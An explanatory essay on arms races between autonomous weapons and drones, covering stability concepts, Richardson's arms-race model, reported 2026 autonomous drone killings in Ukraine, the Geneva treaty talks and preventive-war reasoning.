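# Arms races between autonomous robots: stability, escalation and the speed of mass harm

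## Autonomous robots, arms races and the two meanings of stability

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The US Department of Defense adopted nearly the same definition in 2012. Most of the weapons now under discussion are robots, mainly small aircraft, but also boats, submarines and ground vehicles. Each has sensors to find a target, a computer to recognise it and a charge or gun to destroy it. A swarm is a group of many robots that coordinate with one another, so no person has to steer each one. In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 very small aircraft. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) cites this demonstration as evidence that autonomous weapons need not be big or costly.

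Rival states are building such weapons at the same time, and people often make two claims about where this leads. The first is that wars between robot forces would be short and unstable, because the machines would react to one another faster than any government could decide what to do, fighting could start without anyone choosing it, and the weaker force would be gone within days. The second is that such wars could kill very large numbers of people quickly, since a handful of operators could release thousands of weapons that need no further attention. A usable threshold for mass harm is thousands of deaths or more within hours or days.

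Both claims tend to confuse speed with stability. Speed is how fast a process runs, while stability is whether a disturbance dies away or grows. In July 1914, on a common reading, the European powers hurried to mobilise because each feared being last. That crisis was unstable, but the war that followed lasted four years. An arms race can also be both fast and stable, as when two states each triple their drone fleets within a year and then stop.

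### Degrees of autonomy

Degrees of autonomy differ in what a person still decides after launch. Under remote control, a pilot decides everything, watching video from the drone, steering it by radio and picking the target. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, pictures a Ukrainian soldier flying the P1-SUN interceptor drone this way in September 2026.

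With an automated final approach, the operator still finds and chooses the target, but software then locks on to it and flies the drone the last stretch. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use such drones. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, this had until then been the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war.

Under supervised autonomy, the machine detects, selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Guns that shoot down incoming missiles, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, have worked this way for decades, because a missile can arrive before a crew has time to discuss it. Altmann and Sauer prefer to call these systems automatic. They sit in one place or on a ship or trailer, fire at objects, not people, and repeat pre-programmed actions in fairly predictable surroundings. Altmann and Sauer concede that the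 line is blurry, because some of these systems also fire back at the source of an incoming shell, where there will usually be a crew.

Fully autonomous weapons operate without a human supervisor. The clearest recent example is a version of the Russian Molniya, a cheap attack drone, that flies with a camera and a computer but no antenna, so nobody can call it back. The anti-personnel mine is a much older candidate. In *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report published by Gulf News, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls the mine autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it". Unlike a mine, which stays where somebody put it, the new weapons search for targets and can attack something that no person picked out beforehand.

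The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons covers supervised and full autonomy, but not remote control or the automated final approach, where a person has chosen the target. A remotely controlled drone may look identical to an autonomous one, because the two can differ only in software.

Jamming pushes armies from the first group towards the second. A jammer fills a drone's radio frequencies with noise, so that the pilot's picture breaks up and commands stop arriving. The trouble is usually worst near the target, where the defender has put the jammers and where a low-flying drone drops behind trees and buildings. An automated final approach carries the drone across that last stretch, provided that the operator saw the target before the link failed. If the defender jams a wider area, the link fails before anyone has found a target at all. The attacker must then give up the mission, find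 another way to keep the link, or let software do the finding. (Another way does exist. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio noise cannot affect, at some cost in range and agility.)

In 2017, Altmann and Sauer listed protection from jamming and hijacking among the attractions of autonomy, but they thought speed mattered much more, because a weapon without a communication link does not have to wait for the signal to travel or for the operator to react. In Ukraine so far, protection from jamming and hijacking looks like the stronger motive. Some of the Russian drones without antennas targeted a gas station, an attack that does not require speed.

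The drawback is that people control only what they put into the machine before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) adds in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that on a jammed mission nobody can verify, even afterwards, what the drone saw or aimed at. This is a legal objection, but it also affects how far anyone can trust reports about such weapons.

### Arms-race stability and crisis stability

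In an arms race, rivals increase the number or quality of their forces in response to one another. Altmann and Sauer think the danger is greatest when a new technology seems to offer a clear military advantage and is nearly within reach. Each side then watches the other, guesses at what it does not know, and speeds up its own programme to avoid falling behind.

Cold War analysts came to use "stability" in two senses to say which build-ups were dangerous. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, gives the standard statement of both. Two congressional committees had asked the office, a research arm of the US Congress, to examine President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, nicknamed "Star Wars".

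Arms-race stability, in the office's words, concerns "the effect of planned deployments on the scope and pace of the arms race". An arms race is stable when one side's build-up does not set off ever larger build-ups in response. Deploying a weapon is destabilising if it is likely to prompt a deployment by the other side that then leads the first side to deploy still more. A single response is not enough, because the build-up ends if the rival feels safe after responding once.

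Crisis stability concerns a much shorter period, the days or hours in which two states think war may be close. Here the office asked whether the forces themselves give either side a reason to strike first. It called weapons destabilising if they would give a government in a crisis strong new reasons to use nuclear weapons first, especially in haste, "before there is much time to collect reliable information". The same idea applies to non-nuclear forces, where a crisis is stable if neither side gains by attacking first. An attack is called pre-emptive if a state launches it because it believes the other is about to attack.

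Two states can be stable in one sense and unstable in the other. They could build up weapons for decades without either gaining by striking first, provided that the weapons were hard to destroy. They could also stop building and still have forces that would give an advantage to whichever struck first.

### Missiles with several warheads

The two faults can also be linked. The best-known case is the missile with several warheads that can each strike a separate target, usually called a MIRV, for "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle". Such missiles suit an arms race because if one side builds interceptors, the other can add warheads until there are too many to stop. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the 1980s shield to prompt the same response. It wrote that unless each side was sure it could not afford to counter the other's defences, it "would have a strong incentive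 to increase, rather than decrease, offensive arms levels" (quoted at the time in the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on 'Star Wars'*).

Simple arithmetic shows how the extra warheads affect a crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 1,000 missiles in fixed underground silos and that one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires 500 missiles at 500 silos destroys 400 of them. The attacker then has 500 missiles left and the victim has 600, so striking first has put the attacker behind. Firing all 1,000 missiles widens the gap, leaving the attacker with none and the victim with 200.

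If every missile instead carries ten warheads, as the American Peacekeeper and the Soviet SS-18 did, the attacker can send two warheads to each silo. The chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so each silo has a 96% chance of being destroyed. Covering all 1,000 silos takes 2,000 warheads, which 200 missiles can carry. About 40 of the victim's missiles survive, with 400 warheads, while the attacker still has 800 missiles and 8,000 warheads.

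| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles fired | 500 | 200 |
| Enemy missiles destroyed | 400 | 960 |
| Enemy missiles destroyed per missile fired | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Attacker's missiles left | 500 | 800 |
| Victim's missiles left | 600 | 40 |

Whether striking first is an advantage depends on the ratio of missiles destroyed to missiles fired. If the ratio is below one, the attacker uses up its own missiles faster than it destroys the enemy's. If it is above one, either side gains by striking first, and each can work this out and knows that the other has too. The two sides have equal forces in both columns, so equality does not remove the incentive to strike first. For robots, the corresponding figure is the number of enemy machines that one attacking machine can expect to destroy before they take off.

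This count is narrow, because four hundred surviving warheads could still ruin a country, and both superpowers also kept missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not reliably find. Still, the fear of a first strike was real. *Strategic Defense*, a Heritage Foundation paper from the 1980s, argued that the Soviet build-up of heavy land-based missiles was rapidly undermining crisis stability, because those missiles could destroy much of the American retaliatory force in a pre-emptive attack. The fear also left less time to think, because a government that expects to lose its missiles in their silos is under pressure to launch them on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive. Altmann and Sauer put the time available at 10 to 30 minutes.

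Worry about a first strike also shaped the arms race. It gave governments a reason to put missiles on nuclear submarines, which continued the arms race but made a crisis safer. In arms control, the superpowers limited missile defences and singled out missiles with several warheads for reduction.

### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is a move from peace to war or, during a war, to a higher level of violence. It can be deliberate, when a government chooses to escalate. It can be inadvertent, when a government intends an act but does not foresee its effect. For example, a swarm sent to disable an enemy's air-defence radars might also knock out sensors that detect nuclear missiles, and the enemy might take that for the start of a nuclear attack. It can also be accidental, when nobody intended the act. Altmann and Sauer give the example of two swarms deployed close together in a crisis,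 where control software misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and fires back.

An unstable crisis makes each of these more likely. If the side that waits stands to lose its force, a commander has less reason to hold back and less time to find out whether the flash was a rocket.

### What was in use in late 2026

The earliest reported killing by fully autonomous drones took place in 2024 but was not made public until 10 June 2026, when New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told the magazine that ten quadcopters (small drones with four rotors) flew to the front line near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, entered what he called "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found in a set area. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the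 video", he said, as quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. His company has not repeated the test.

So nobody watched the attack. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that drones with human pilots later flew over to inspect the result and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, from which the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. They may well be right, but the account comes from a man who makes drones for a living, and artillery, mines and piloted drones also kill soldiers on that front.

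Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut, and notes that Ukraine officially fields no weapon that selects and engages targets without human involvement. German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) treated the story as an arms maker's claim. Other retellings have claimed more than the evidence supports. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) wrote that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports "at least two" dead where the original said "a couple". Several accounts also call the ten drones a swarm without describing any coordination among them. The established fact is that a named executive has said on the record that this happened.

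The second case has physical evidence behind it. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone responsible had been fully autonomous, relying on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. Meduza sets out their reasons:

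- The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for talking to an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted any radio signal.
- Inside the drones were Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that Nvidia does not sell them in Russia but that resale markets do offer them.
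- Investigators could read the unencrypted module from the drone that struck the city. It held terrain images for navigation, and code that, they said, showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

On this account, operators sent the drone to a particular gas station, and its software then chose the propane tanks as the target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that operators sent it to that station. Choosing the tanks on its own is enough to make the drone an autonomous weapon, though one with limited freedom. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the drone hitting a wall and exploding before it reached the tanks. The software had therefore chosen an object, and the three people died because the drone missed it.

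The deaths, the place and the date are not in doubt. There is good evidence that the drones had computers and no antennas. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones and photographed the module in each, although the article does not show the remains of the drone that caused the deaths. The account of how the software made its choice depends on what Ukrainian experts say they found in the code, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The evidence is still much stronger than for Bakhmut, where there is no wreckage or code to examine.

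Elsewhere, autonomous systems are mostly still in trials. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths from those tests were publicly known by late August. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that will need a human only at the last step, Small Wars Journal reports. In September the AI company Anthropic said it had stopped a group in Russia from using its model Claude to write software for a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026).

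In mid-November, on the eve of treaty talks in Geneva, AFP reported that autonomous weapons were "not yet in widespread use", though analysts had noted their deployment by Russia in Ukraine and in American attacks on Iran. AI that helps people choose targets is much further along. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that American forces had engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026, which he cited as an example of AI's growing role in generating targets. If a person approves each strike, such a system is not an autonomous weapon. But at 1,000 targets a day, each approval may get little thought, and de Roucy-Rochegonde worries that the operator may end up rubber-stamping the system's choices.

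## Arms-race stability: when one side's robots call for more on the other

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson expressed arms-race stability in two equations in the 1930s, half a century before the Office of Technology Assessment defined it. The equations are still the simplest way to see why some build-ups stop and others do not.

### Richardson's model

Let x be the number of robots one state has and y the number its rival has. Richardson supposed that the two forces change over time like this:

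dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of the first equation, dx/dt, is the speed at which the first state's force grows, say in thousands of robots a year. Three things determine it:

- ky is the reaction to the rival. For every robot the rival has, the first state adds k robots a year.
- −ax is the drag from the state's own force. Robots cost money, need upkeep, wear out and go out of date, so each one the state already has slows further growth by a.
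- g is what the state would build each year even if the rival had nothing, whether from ambition, an old grievance or fear of somebody else.

The letters l, b and h do the same work for the rival.

To see when the growth stops, suppose the rival acquires one extra robot and keeps it. The first state adds robots until the drag balances the reaction, which happens once it has added k/a of them. Each of those leads the rival to add l/b, so the original robot has come back as (k/a) × (l/b) new ones. If that product is one half, the following rounds bring a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the total never passes two. If the product is more than one, every round is bigger than the last. A ceiling therefore exists when kl/ab is less than one, or, in the usual form, when

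ab > kl.

Setting both growth rates to zero and solving gives the ceiling, x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). As kl approaches ab from below, the denominator shrinks and the ceiling rises. Once kl is larger than ab, the formula gives negative forces (for positive g and h), so there is no level at which the two sides would settle. Because g and h do not appear in this condition, ambition and grievance affect how high the ceiling is but not whether there is one.

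For example, if a, b, g and h all equal 1, k equals l, and both sides start at zero, their forces stay equal and the ceiling is 1/(1 − k).

| | k = l = 0.5 | k = l = 0.9 | k = l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's force after 2 years | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| After 5 years | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| After 10 years | 2.0 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| After 20 years | 2.0 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 10 | none |

With k at 1.1, growth settles at about 10% a year, so each force doubles roughly every seven years for as long as the equations hold. After two years, the race that will stop at 10 and the race that will never stop differ by about a fifth. That is well within the error of most intelligence estimates, so someone watching a real build-up might not be able to tell which race was under way.

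If every coefficient triples, the race with no ceiling doubles every two years and four months instead of every seven years, and the others reach their ceilings in a third of the time. The ceilings are still 2 and 10, because ab and kl have both gone up ninefold. Speeding up the whole process does not change its stability, but changing the reaction relative to the drag would. If some new technology tripled k and l alone, from 0.5 to 1.5, a race that used to stop at 2 would no longer stop.

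Richardson tried the idea on the years before 1914, adding up the military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. The total went from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and each year's rise was close to 0.73 times the amount by which the total exceeded £194 million. At that rate, the excess doubled about once a year. The fit is impressive, but the straight line rests on only four points. Richardson himself said that the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes do stop to think, and they also run out of money, so a race that grows without limit in the model must end in some way the model leaves out.

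### The security dilemma

The model takes k as given. The American political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained why it might be high or low. The security dilemma is that a state which arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too, and everybody may end up worse off even though nobody wanted a war. Jervis thought the dilemma's severity depended on two variables.

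One factor is the offence-defence balance, meaning how much it costs to take or destroy something compared with what it costs to protect it. Jervis asked whether it takes more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. This ratio is close to Richardson's k/a. If each side needs $1.20 to offset a dollar, the product of the two ratios is 1.44 and the build-up has no ceiling. If each needs 80 cents, the product is 0.64 and the build-up has a ceiling.

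The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a state can make itself safer without frightening its neighbour. Suppose k and l are both 1.1, so that the race has no ceiling, but half of each side's weapons plainly cannot attack anyone. If each side reacts only to the rest of its rival's weapons, the effective figure drops to 0.55 and the race stops at about 2.2.

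Jervis called a situation doubly dangerous if attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones, and doubly stable if defence has the advantage and the weapons can be told apart. The other two cases fall between these. If attack has the advantage but the weapons can be told apart, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying defensive weapons, and it gets some warning when a neighbour buys offensive ones. If defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, states still alarm each other, but none needs many weapons to feel safe.

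Robots do badly on the second variable because it is often hard to tell whether they are meant for attack or defence. The same quadcopter can drop a charge on soldiers attacking a trench or on the soldiers defending it. A short range can help, since a drone that flies ten kilometres is no threat to a distant capital unless something carries it closer. Two American fighter jets have already released a swarm of Perdix micro-drones in flight, at 0.6 times the speed of sound. A gun bolted to a ship's deck is easier to recognise as defensive, and so is an interceptor drone built to chase other drones, although different software could let the interceptor attack other targets.

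### The case for a robot arms race

Altmann and Sauer think autonomous weapons could well set off a destabilising arms race. Four of their premises are about the technology, and each can be read as a claim about part of Richardson's equations.

The first factor is cheap parts, which reduce the drag in the model because each robot takes less out of the budget. In 2017 the example was lidar, the laser sensor that gives a self-driving car its view of the road, whose price had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia, with a computer of about the same price, are a more recent example. Lower drag can remove the ceiling altogether, as it does when k and l are 0.9 and a and b fall from 1 to 0.8. But cheap drones also break and go out of date quickly, and a state that must keep replacing its stock has more drag than one that buys a tank and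 stores it for thirty years.

The next premise is that rivals can copy the software. Sensors and warheads limit what a weapon can do, but autonomy is mostly code, which a rival can copy for free or steal over a network. Altmann and Sauer therefore doubt that any technical lead would last. They add that any country developing remotely controlled armed drones could build an autonomous weapon of some kind, and the number of such countries rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016. A rival may also get the software from a captured drone, as the unencrypted module in Zaporizhzhia showed. All this makes replies faster, but it is less clear that it makes them larger, because a lead that will last only six months is less worth racing for.

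Autonomous weapons are hard to keep from anyone because their parts come from civilian supply chains. A nuclear programme needs ores and centrifuges, which governments can watch for. An autonomous weapon needs nothing so unusual, so export controls have little to restrict. Less scrupulous states and armed groups could build crude versions that no professional army would accept. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), a study of how smaller wars might contribute to larger disasters, gives some evidence of how quickly drones spread. It cites a count of drone attacks by Mexican cartels that rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 in the first half of 2023. The study notes that human skill, not AI, was what had spread up to then.

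The number of participants matters more than it might seem. Let several states each react to all the others with k = 0.4, keeping a and g at 1. Two such states stop at about 1.7 each, and three stop at 5. Four never stop, because each now faces three rivals and 3 × 0.4 is more than 1. Every pair in that group would have been stable by itself. (States that count some of the others as allies will react less, so this is a worst case.)

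The last of the four premises is that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from outside. A government that sees 10,000 enemy drones and believes a tenth of them are autonomous cannot tell which ones are, or whether the share will be the same next week. A cautious planner therefore prepares as if all 10,000 were autonomous, which raises k.

Altmann and Sauer also quote Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in March 2016 that the United States would not let a machine make lethal decisions, except where things happen faster than people can react. Work acknowledged that a rival might be more willing to let machines make them, in which case "we'll have to make decisions on how we can best compete".

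These premises make a good case that the weapons will spread and that rivals will respond quickly, but they don't show that the escalation would continue without limit. Altmann and Sauer conclude that if one leading state deployed autonomous weapons, others would very likely follow suit, which is only one round of an arms race. Whether more rounds follow depends largely on the offence-defence balance. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer said it was still unclear how the contest between drones and countermeasures would turn out. The possible countermeasures they listed included lasers, microwaves, nets and trained hunting birds.

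### Race or modernisation

Some analysts doubt that "arms race" is the right description at all. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written widely on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the term should mean an abnormally fast, competitive growth in arms. American military spending on AI, at under 1% of the defence budget, did not qualify. Scharre thought that armies were adopting AI much as they had adopted computers, because it is useful for a great many things. (The article was not meant to be comforting. It warned that competition might still lead states to field systems before they were safe.)

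Richardson's equations make this objection precise. The term g represents ordinary modernisation, the build-up that would happen without a rival. If g = 5 and k = 0.1 on both sides, each force at first grows five times as fast as in the earlier examples. That growth would look alarming on a graph, but each force levels off at about 5.6 and would have reached 5 without the other state. Distinguishing a race from modernisation therefore requires knowing what each state would have bought anyway, which no state publishes.

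The spending figures in Scharre's article are now old. Russia and Ukraine each make small drones by the million, which is hard to call routine modernisation. But they are at war, and much of the output replaces drones their armies used up or lost in the past few weeks, so their production is weak evidence about what two states at peace would do.

A war can start an arms race among the states watching it. Kempkey and her co-authors judge it likely that smaller wars speed up military competition in AI, by showing what works on the battlefield and by spreading it. They say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are already exchanging know-how. These findings are limited because the study's probabilities concern the direction of an effect and not its size, and because the effect on the risk of great-power war depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence.

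### Whether drones favour the defender

In Ukraine's land war, drones seem so far to have helped the defender. Small drones watch the front continuously and can hit almost anything that moves within several kilometres of it, so attackers struggle to mass troops and vehicles without losing them. Russia took roughly 4,200 square kilometres in 2024, about 0.7% of Ukraine, according to the Institute for the Study of War's maps, and suffered very heavy losses. Mines, artillery and a shortage of trained infantry also slowed the advance. Still, if robots make land hard to take, a state can feel safe with fewer of them than its neighbour has, and k should be low.

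Evidence from earlier wars is similar. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara and colleagues (2022) examined the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They concluded that drones were vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare and needed plenty of support from other forces to be effective, although many observers had credited them with making attack easier. Autonomous drones are less vulnerable to electronic warfare because they can operate without the communication link that jamming disrupts.

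When the aim is to destroy targets rather than take land, the balance between attack and defence depends on what the defender shoots with. Both sides in Ukraine send long-range drones at power stations, refineries and airfields hundreds of kilometres behind the front. Suppose an attack drone costs $30,000. A defender who shoots it down with a $3 million missile spends a hundred times as much as the attacker. A defender using $3,000 interceptor drones that hit half the time spends about $6,000 per kill, a fifth of what the attacker spent.

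The defender can lose that advantage when it has several places to protect, because the attacker chooses where to send the drones. A raid by 100 drones costs $3 million, and stopping it takes about 200 interceptors, which cost $600,000. But if there are ten cities and interceptors cannot get from one to another in time, each city needs its own 200. That costs $6 million, twice what the attacker spends. The figures are invented, but real attackers can concentrate their forces, and swarms are attractive partly because they can saturate a defence in one place.

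So the evidence from Ukraine supports a low k for states that mainly fear invasion and a higher one for states that mainly fear bombardment. The same drones produce both results, so it is hard to say that robots in general favour attack or defence. Stability also depends on whether an attacker can destroy the defender's robots on the ground, since that would give both states a reason to strike first.

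### Arms races and war in the historical record

Even an arms race with no limit does not necessarily end in war. Political scientists have tried to measure how often arms races do, and their estimates vary considerably with the method.

Michael Wallace began the argument with *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which covered 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. He classed a dispute as following an arms race if both sides' military spending had grown unusually fast over the previous decade. War broke out in 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race (82%) and in 3 of the other 71 (4%), a difference that is very large for this field.

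Critics soon noticed that many of the 23 came from Wallace's decision to count pairs of states, which made a world war with many participants appear as many separate wars, each following its own arms race. Paul Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) combined such cases and used a simpler measure, counting a mutual build-up only when both sides had raised spending by at least 8% a year for three years. The effect largely disappeared. War followed 3 of the 12 disputes that came after a mutual build-up (25%) and 10 of the 74 that did not (14%). If one of those three disputes had ended peacefully, the first figure would have been 17%.

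Both designs start from disputes, so neither can show whether an arms race makes a dispute more likely. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, instead followed rivals, pairs of states that see each other as enemies and expect trouble, from 1816 to 1993. They found that rivals in arms races had more disputes and more wars. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011), in *Just Part of the Game?*, compared rivals with other states and found the link between arms races and war mainly in rivalries, particularly long-standing ones.

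This finding may mean that arms races are dangerous only when the parties already have something to fight about, or that hostility causes both the arms and the wars, with the arms race adding little. Statistics of this kind cannot fully separate the two explanations, because nobody assigns arms races to pairs of states at random. Either way, the finding is little reason to worry less about robots, since the states with the most reason to race, such as the United States and China or India and Pakistan, are already rivals.

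These studies are also hard to apply to drones because they measure build-ups by total spending or troop numbers. A state with a $50 billion defence budget could buy a million drones at $1,000 each with 2% of that budget. The purchase would transform its army but fall far short of Diehl's 8% threshold.

### Whether a treaty could set a ceiling

Since the technology sets no ceiling on the number of robots, states might try to impose one directly by treaty. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe did this for tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, which are large and come from a small number of factories that inspectors can visit. A limit on small drones would be harder to verify, because they fit in a van and a workshop can assemble them from parts on general sale.

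Altmann and Sauer favour banning autonomous attack instead of limiting the number of machines. Their precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which allows other uses of lasers. Their ban would similarly let states use drones, computers and image-recognition software, provided that a person chose the target.

Limits on autonomous drones would be hard to verify because a drone's autonomy may depend on a single software setting. Inspectors couldn't check that setting by counting or measuring the drones, and no state would let foreigners read the software that runs its weapons. Even if one did, it could switch autonomy back on within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

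Altmann and Sauer propose that every relevant weapon system carry a "glass box" that securely records the sensor data and commands passing between the machine and its operators. A state that suspected another of an illegal autonomous attack could demand the record. The accused state would hand it over, encrypted, to an international monitoring body, which would look for evidence that a person had selected the target. Tamper-resistant databases might help make the records trustworthy.

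This would work something like a flight recorder, with some of the same limits. A record stored on an attack drone is destroyed when the drone explodes, so a copy would have to survive at the operator's end. If jamming cut the link partway through the flight, the copy would end there, and investigators would have to guess what the drone did next. A guilty state might also refuse to produce any records. Other states could infer something from the refusal, though perhaps not enough to act on. The Zaporizhzhia investigators did better with wreckage, but they were lucky to find an unencrypted module and a drone with no antenna.

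These measures would limit the build-up only indirectly. If every attack needs a human decision, the number of operators limits how many drones can attack at once, however many the state owns. A state with 5,000 trained pilots and 500,000 drones would be much less frightening than its drone count suggests. But this reassures rivals only if they believe the pilots are necessary. A record released after an attack cannot show them that beforehand, and a state could remove the requirement with a software update.

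### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty has 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, including a ban on blinding lasers. Its decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them.

For the past few years the parties had left the subject to a group of government experts, whose instructions were to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 2025). The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The report included an agreed text defining the weapons, which Geo News called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Human Rights Watch complained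 that the report understated the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for starting negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

Support for negotiations looked broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A few days earlier, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, had circulated a draft mandate. It proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, though seven countries wanted to finish a year sooner.

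The parties met for their review conference from 16 November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who wants a treaty and writes with evident frustration, describes how the wording changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed the proposal for a binding protocol. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to define, and overnight it was reduced to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

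The conference therefore gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This goes somewhat further than the group's old instructions, which covered only elements of an instrument. Swiss officials, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had failed to agree a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

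The objections came from Russia and the United States, two of the states whose build-ups matter most. Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) notes that the US prefers a standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgement, which would be hard to check against any sealed record. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and these states could adopt a treaty outside the convention. The treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, and a ceiling that doesn't apply to the largest builders does little to lower any other state's k.

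The parties to the convention have put off deciding whether the new text will be binding until they finish drafting it. That decision will also require consensus, so Moscow and Washington will each still be able to block it in 2028.

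## Rapid build-ups and the motive for preventive war

An arms race can cause a war long before it reaches any ceiling. A state that is falling behind may choose to fight while it still has a fair chance of winning. This would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later, whereas a state launches a pre-emptive attack because it expects to be attacked at any moment. Richardson's equations leave out the preventive motive because they track the size of two forces but not whether either state would rather fight than wait.

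### The commitment problem

The American political scientist James Fearon set out the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so a deal that divided the prize according to each side's chances of winning would leave both better off than fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why states might still fail to reach one. The first is that each knows its own strength better than its rival does and has reason to bluff. The second, the commitment problem, can arise even when both agree on the odds. Nobody can enforce the deal later, so a side that is about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand better terms. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced several apparently different causes of war to the same source, a large and rapid shift in power.

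Suppose two states, one of them declining, dispute a province with a total value of 1. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now and would lose 0.1 from the fighting, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to it. The winner keeps the province permanently. In its calculations, the declining state gives this year 10% of the weight and all later years combined 90%.

The most the rival can offer the declining state this year is the whole province, which is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. From next year the rival will be stronger and will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting then. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 20%, that is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, or 0.09 after applying the 90% weight on later years. The best peaceful deal is therefore worth 0.19, less than half the value of fighting, so the state attacks. If its chance falls only to 45%, the later years are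 worth 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 and the deal is worth 0.415, so the state waits.

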